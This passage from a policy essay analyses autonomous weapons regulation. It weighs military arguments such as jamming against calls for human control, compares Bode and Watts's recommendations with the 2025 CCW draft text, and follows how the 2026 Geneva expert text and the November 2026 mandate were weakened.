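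Jamming gives armies a reason to use autonomous munitions. If an enemy cuts the data link, a munition that needs approval may have to abandon its attack, while one that selects its own target can continue. Honchar also said that armies need to process information and decide at machine speed. One compromise would let the operator choose a target while the link works and let the munition follow that target after the link fails, so a person would still have selected it. But this would not help if the jamming began before the operator found a target, and a treaty would then require an army to forgo some attacks in a war it might be losing.

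A state may also fear that its rivals will not comply. Humanitarian law generally binds a state even when its enemy breaks the rules, but governments do reconsider treaties when they feel threatened. More than 160 states joined the 1997 landmine ban even though the United States, Russia and China did not, but in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia.

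Jamming and rivalry are strong reasons not to require human approval for every strike, especially strikes on radars or tanks far from civilians. They are weaker reasons not to ban autonomous attacks on people or in towns, because a munition that loses its data link does not get better at recognising civilians. A treaty could treat these cases differently. Bode and Watts describe growing support in 2023 for a two-tier approach, which would prohibit weapons that can operate without human control and regulate autonomy in the rest.

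### The draft text in Geneva

States discuss AWS mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block a decision. In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. The group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and worked from a text that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising.

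The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. A system still counts if a person set the target parameters beforehand, so the draft covers the original Harpy. It probably doesn't cover a munition whose operator approves each strike, unless "can" includes latent capabilities. The draft therefore does little to address Bode and Watts's main worry about supervised weapons, which is that approval may become nominal.

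Under the draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that states use these systems lawfully. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair had moved this phrase from the part on existing law to the part on obligations specific to AWS. This made it look more like a new duty, but the measures that give it content are things states "should" do. The draft is firmer on predictability and prohibits using these systems when their effects cannot be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires.

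| Recommendation by Bode and Watts | Closest provision in the December 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Real-time human assessment of each attack | "Context-appropriate" judgement and control, with a human assessment of legal obligations; no duty to approve each strike |
| Limits on duration and area | States should limit both, along with target types and the number of attacks |
| No machine learning in targeting | States should prevent systems from significantly changing mission parameters on their own, including through real-time learning |
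| No AWS in populated areas | A "defined perimeter", but no ban for towns |
| No AWS against people; only objects military by nature | States should restrict use to "military objects"; no explicit ban on targeting people |
| Publication of details on control and training | Training for operators and voluntary exchanges about legal reviews; no duty to publish |

The limits on duration and area appear in the draft almost as Bode and Watts proposed them, and four of their other proposals appear in weaker forms. Instead of publication, the draft includes only the related ideas of training and voluntary exchange. These similarities do not show that the report influenced the draft, because the ICRC had proposed most of the same ideas two years before the report. Bode's later work does have a documented link to policy discussions. The 2025 note, which repeats the findings on loitering munitions,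 was written for the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, a Dutch government initiative. The note does not represent the Commission's views.

In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. It also objected that the December draft had dropped the call for effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible.

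The experts adopted their final text on 4 September 2026, after further cuts. According to a Washington Post story summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), American and Russian diplomats forced out a requirement that people review targets selected by AI. The newspaper also reported that they deleted wording about "predictable and reliable" operation in the last 15 hours of the talks (Yu, *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, 2026). The story relied on documents and three unnamed sources, but Austria's public complaint that important paragraphs were deleted at the last minute supports part of it.

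Even the language that remained is open to dispute. In a statement transcribed by the United Nations, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still considered the final text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

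### The agreement of November 2026

The CCW's parties met from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. The United States and others opposed a specific mandate for these negotiations.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the mandate changed during the final days. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, opponents had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate" and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". At about two on Saturday morning, the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions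 and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3.30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was no longer in the text.

The parties agreed on 21 November to develop an instrument by consensus over the next two years, but did not decide whether it will be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, said the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026.

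The parties could still adopt the result as a binding protocol despite the change from "negotiate" to "elaborate". But Russia and the United States can each block adoption, and neither has accepted that new binding rules are needed. A consensus text in 2028 may therefore do little more than restate existing law and add voluntary measures.

Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules must pursue them elsewhere. They could start in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A year later it voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations in New York. These resolutions are not binding, but they show that a majority could begin treaty negotiations without Russian or American consent. A treaty could set stricter rules on human control, but it would bind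 only the states that joined, and some of the largest makers and users of loitering munitions would probably stay out.
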